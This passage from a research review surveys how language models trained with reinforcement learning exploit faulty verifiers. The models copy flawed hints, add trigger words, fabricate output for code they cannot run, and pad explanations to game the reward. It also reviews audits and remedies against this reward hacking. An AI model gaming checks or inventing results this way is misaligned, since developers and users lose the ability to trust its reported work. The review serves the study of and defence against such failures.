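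Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given lookup table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last pair was right but whose earlier pairs contained errors, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The model first learned from examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained with reinforcement learning for 20 rounds on a total of 320 responses. The results table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

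| | Correct | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The last row is the more useful result, because with full auditing a developer knows the true label of every response and could train on it directly. It took only 72 audits per run on average. Preserving the acceptance rate sped up learning but didn't improve the outcome. A simpler version that subtracts the whole gradient of the errors reached 96.1% while auditing the same share of responses.

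The task also made it easier for audits to work, because the model could already carry out both the correct procedure and the shortcut. A few dozen labels only had to train it to choose the correct one. The audits were also error-free.

### Plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They then trained two base models and measured pass@1 with the original checker.

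| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word that suits correct working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word that suits imitation code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

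The last two rows differ because the models learned different behaviors along with the words. In the first case, they added the word to working that was mostly correct. Soon nearly every response got a label of 1, so the labels in each group were equal and learning stopped at a plateau. In the second case, the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. The checker accepted these responses too, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

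Systematic false negatives did less damage, because a model can avoid them only by giving correct answers in another form. When the checker rejected all correct answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

To predict whether an error leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage, according to the perfect checker, of the responses that contain the trigger. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-token triggers and describe four in detail:

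| Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |

A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse, while a rare one faded as correct responses without it became more likely. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and led to plateaus. Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by saying that damage follows the product of a trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage, but these four cases don't fit that rule. The rare trigger with a negative advantage has a product between that of the common one and those of the positive triggers, but its final reward is the highest of the four. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but give no formula.

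The error rate explains little here. The first trigger would have started with a false-positive rate of roughly 13%, so J was about 0.87. Rad and colleagues found that random errors mainly slow learning when J is well above 0. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on one side of the right answer instead of both. This halved the range of accepted errors, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo.

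The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the word linked to imitation code worked 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity uses the perfect checker's labels and doesn't depend on how often the error occurs. A likelier reason is that correct responses always got a 1, so they eventually earned more than responses using a trigger that worked half the time.

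The pattern held across three random seeds and appeared again in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the runs used one kind of arithmetic problem with artificial errors.

### Errors in real verifiers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using a rule-based checker and a small language model that rechecked the answers it rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second checker, the best average score rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned this model as a verifier, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of difficult answers. But when they used it in training, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted, and the best score was only 55.6%. A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning showed no sign of being exploited.

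Gupta and Joshi describe more extreme cases with judging models. In one, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short, empty phrase. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into blank responses, within about 170 steps.

Exploitation can also be partial and hard to see. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which features determined each decision, so they logged the true quality of every explanation alongside the verifier's label. One verifier checked only whether the features in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. It didn't penalize irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. Its verifier score ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from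 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

Some naturally occurring verifier errors do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained pairs of models on the same 250 programming tasks with the same random seeds. One model in each pair got its labels from a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the extra tests. On new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

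That bound is only weakly reassuring. Training improved both groups by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit. False positives stayed at about 15% of the accepted programs throughout, which is stronger evidence that the models weren't learning to exploit the tests. The untrained models also made the same kinds of mistakes. About half of the false positives weren't truly wrong programs, and most of those reflected faults in the extra tests or their inputs.

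One reason for the difference may be that each weak test suite accepts its own mistakes, whereas a single phrase can fool a judge on every prompt. Li and colleagues tested this idea with a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. The verifier accepted one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts, and they varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Because all prompts share the model's parameters, accepting an answer on one prompt makes it more likely on every prompt, and rejecting it on one makes it less likely on every prompt.

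Before training, 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for all prompts, the share ended at 16.0%, though this varied widely between runs. The increase with a shared wrong answer was much clearer under GRPO with sampled responses. When each prompt had its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer made no difference. Li and colleagues offer this effect of shared errors as a hypothesis about earlier language-model results but have not tested it on those models.

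### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

A false-positive rate is an average over the wrong responses a policy produces, so it changes when the policy changes, even if the verifier stays the same. The last-digit checker accepts 67% of wrong responses at first and 98% in the last row of the table, while the share of accepted responses that are correct drops from 33% to 17%. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps.

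Gupta and Joshi report similar changes with less artificial rewards. When a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Another run rewarded the policy for agreeing with its own most common answer. Over roughly 260 steps, the share of these rewards that were accurate fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward rose.

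Tests before training can still help identify which tasks or types of failure to check. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later have the most rewarded false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This rate, the direction of the verifier's errors, and a short trial run together predicted the type of failure but not the size of the loss.

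### Remedies

The number of errors that a verifier fix removes can be a poor measure of its value. Li and colleagues compared two fixes that removed equally many accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer shared by all prompts, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single prompts. The first led to accuracy 8 points higher than the second at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another. When the errors were specific to single prompts, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it preserved errors that training would otherwise have suppressed.

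Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. One tested VeriGate, which limits exploitation by using step scores only when every response in a group fails. The table lists other remedies from their survey.

| Remedy | Reported effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a judge on inputs that fooled it | Average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, with none of the eight earlier collapses | New inputs still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time |
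| Check a logic rule on an equivalent problem with different names | Almost no gap between the label and the true reward | Suits only tasks with such equivalents |
| Reduce the advantage of responses whose internal activations resemble a shortcut | Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and programming accuracy rose from 1.2% to 12.0% | Needs access to the model's activations; covers one kind of exploit |
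| Repair the 18 weakest test suites | About half of the reward for false positives disappeared | Covers only the suites that someone has examined |

Another option is to occasionally use an accurate but resource-intensive verifier. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to make learning slow down rather than plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so nearly all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect one.
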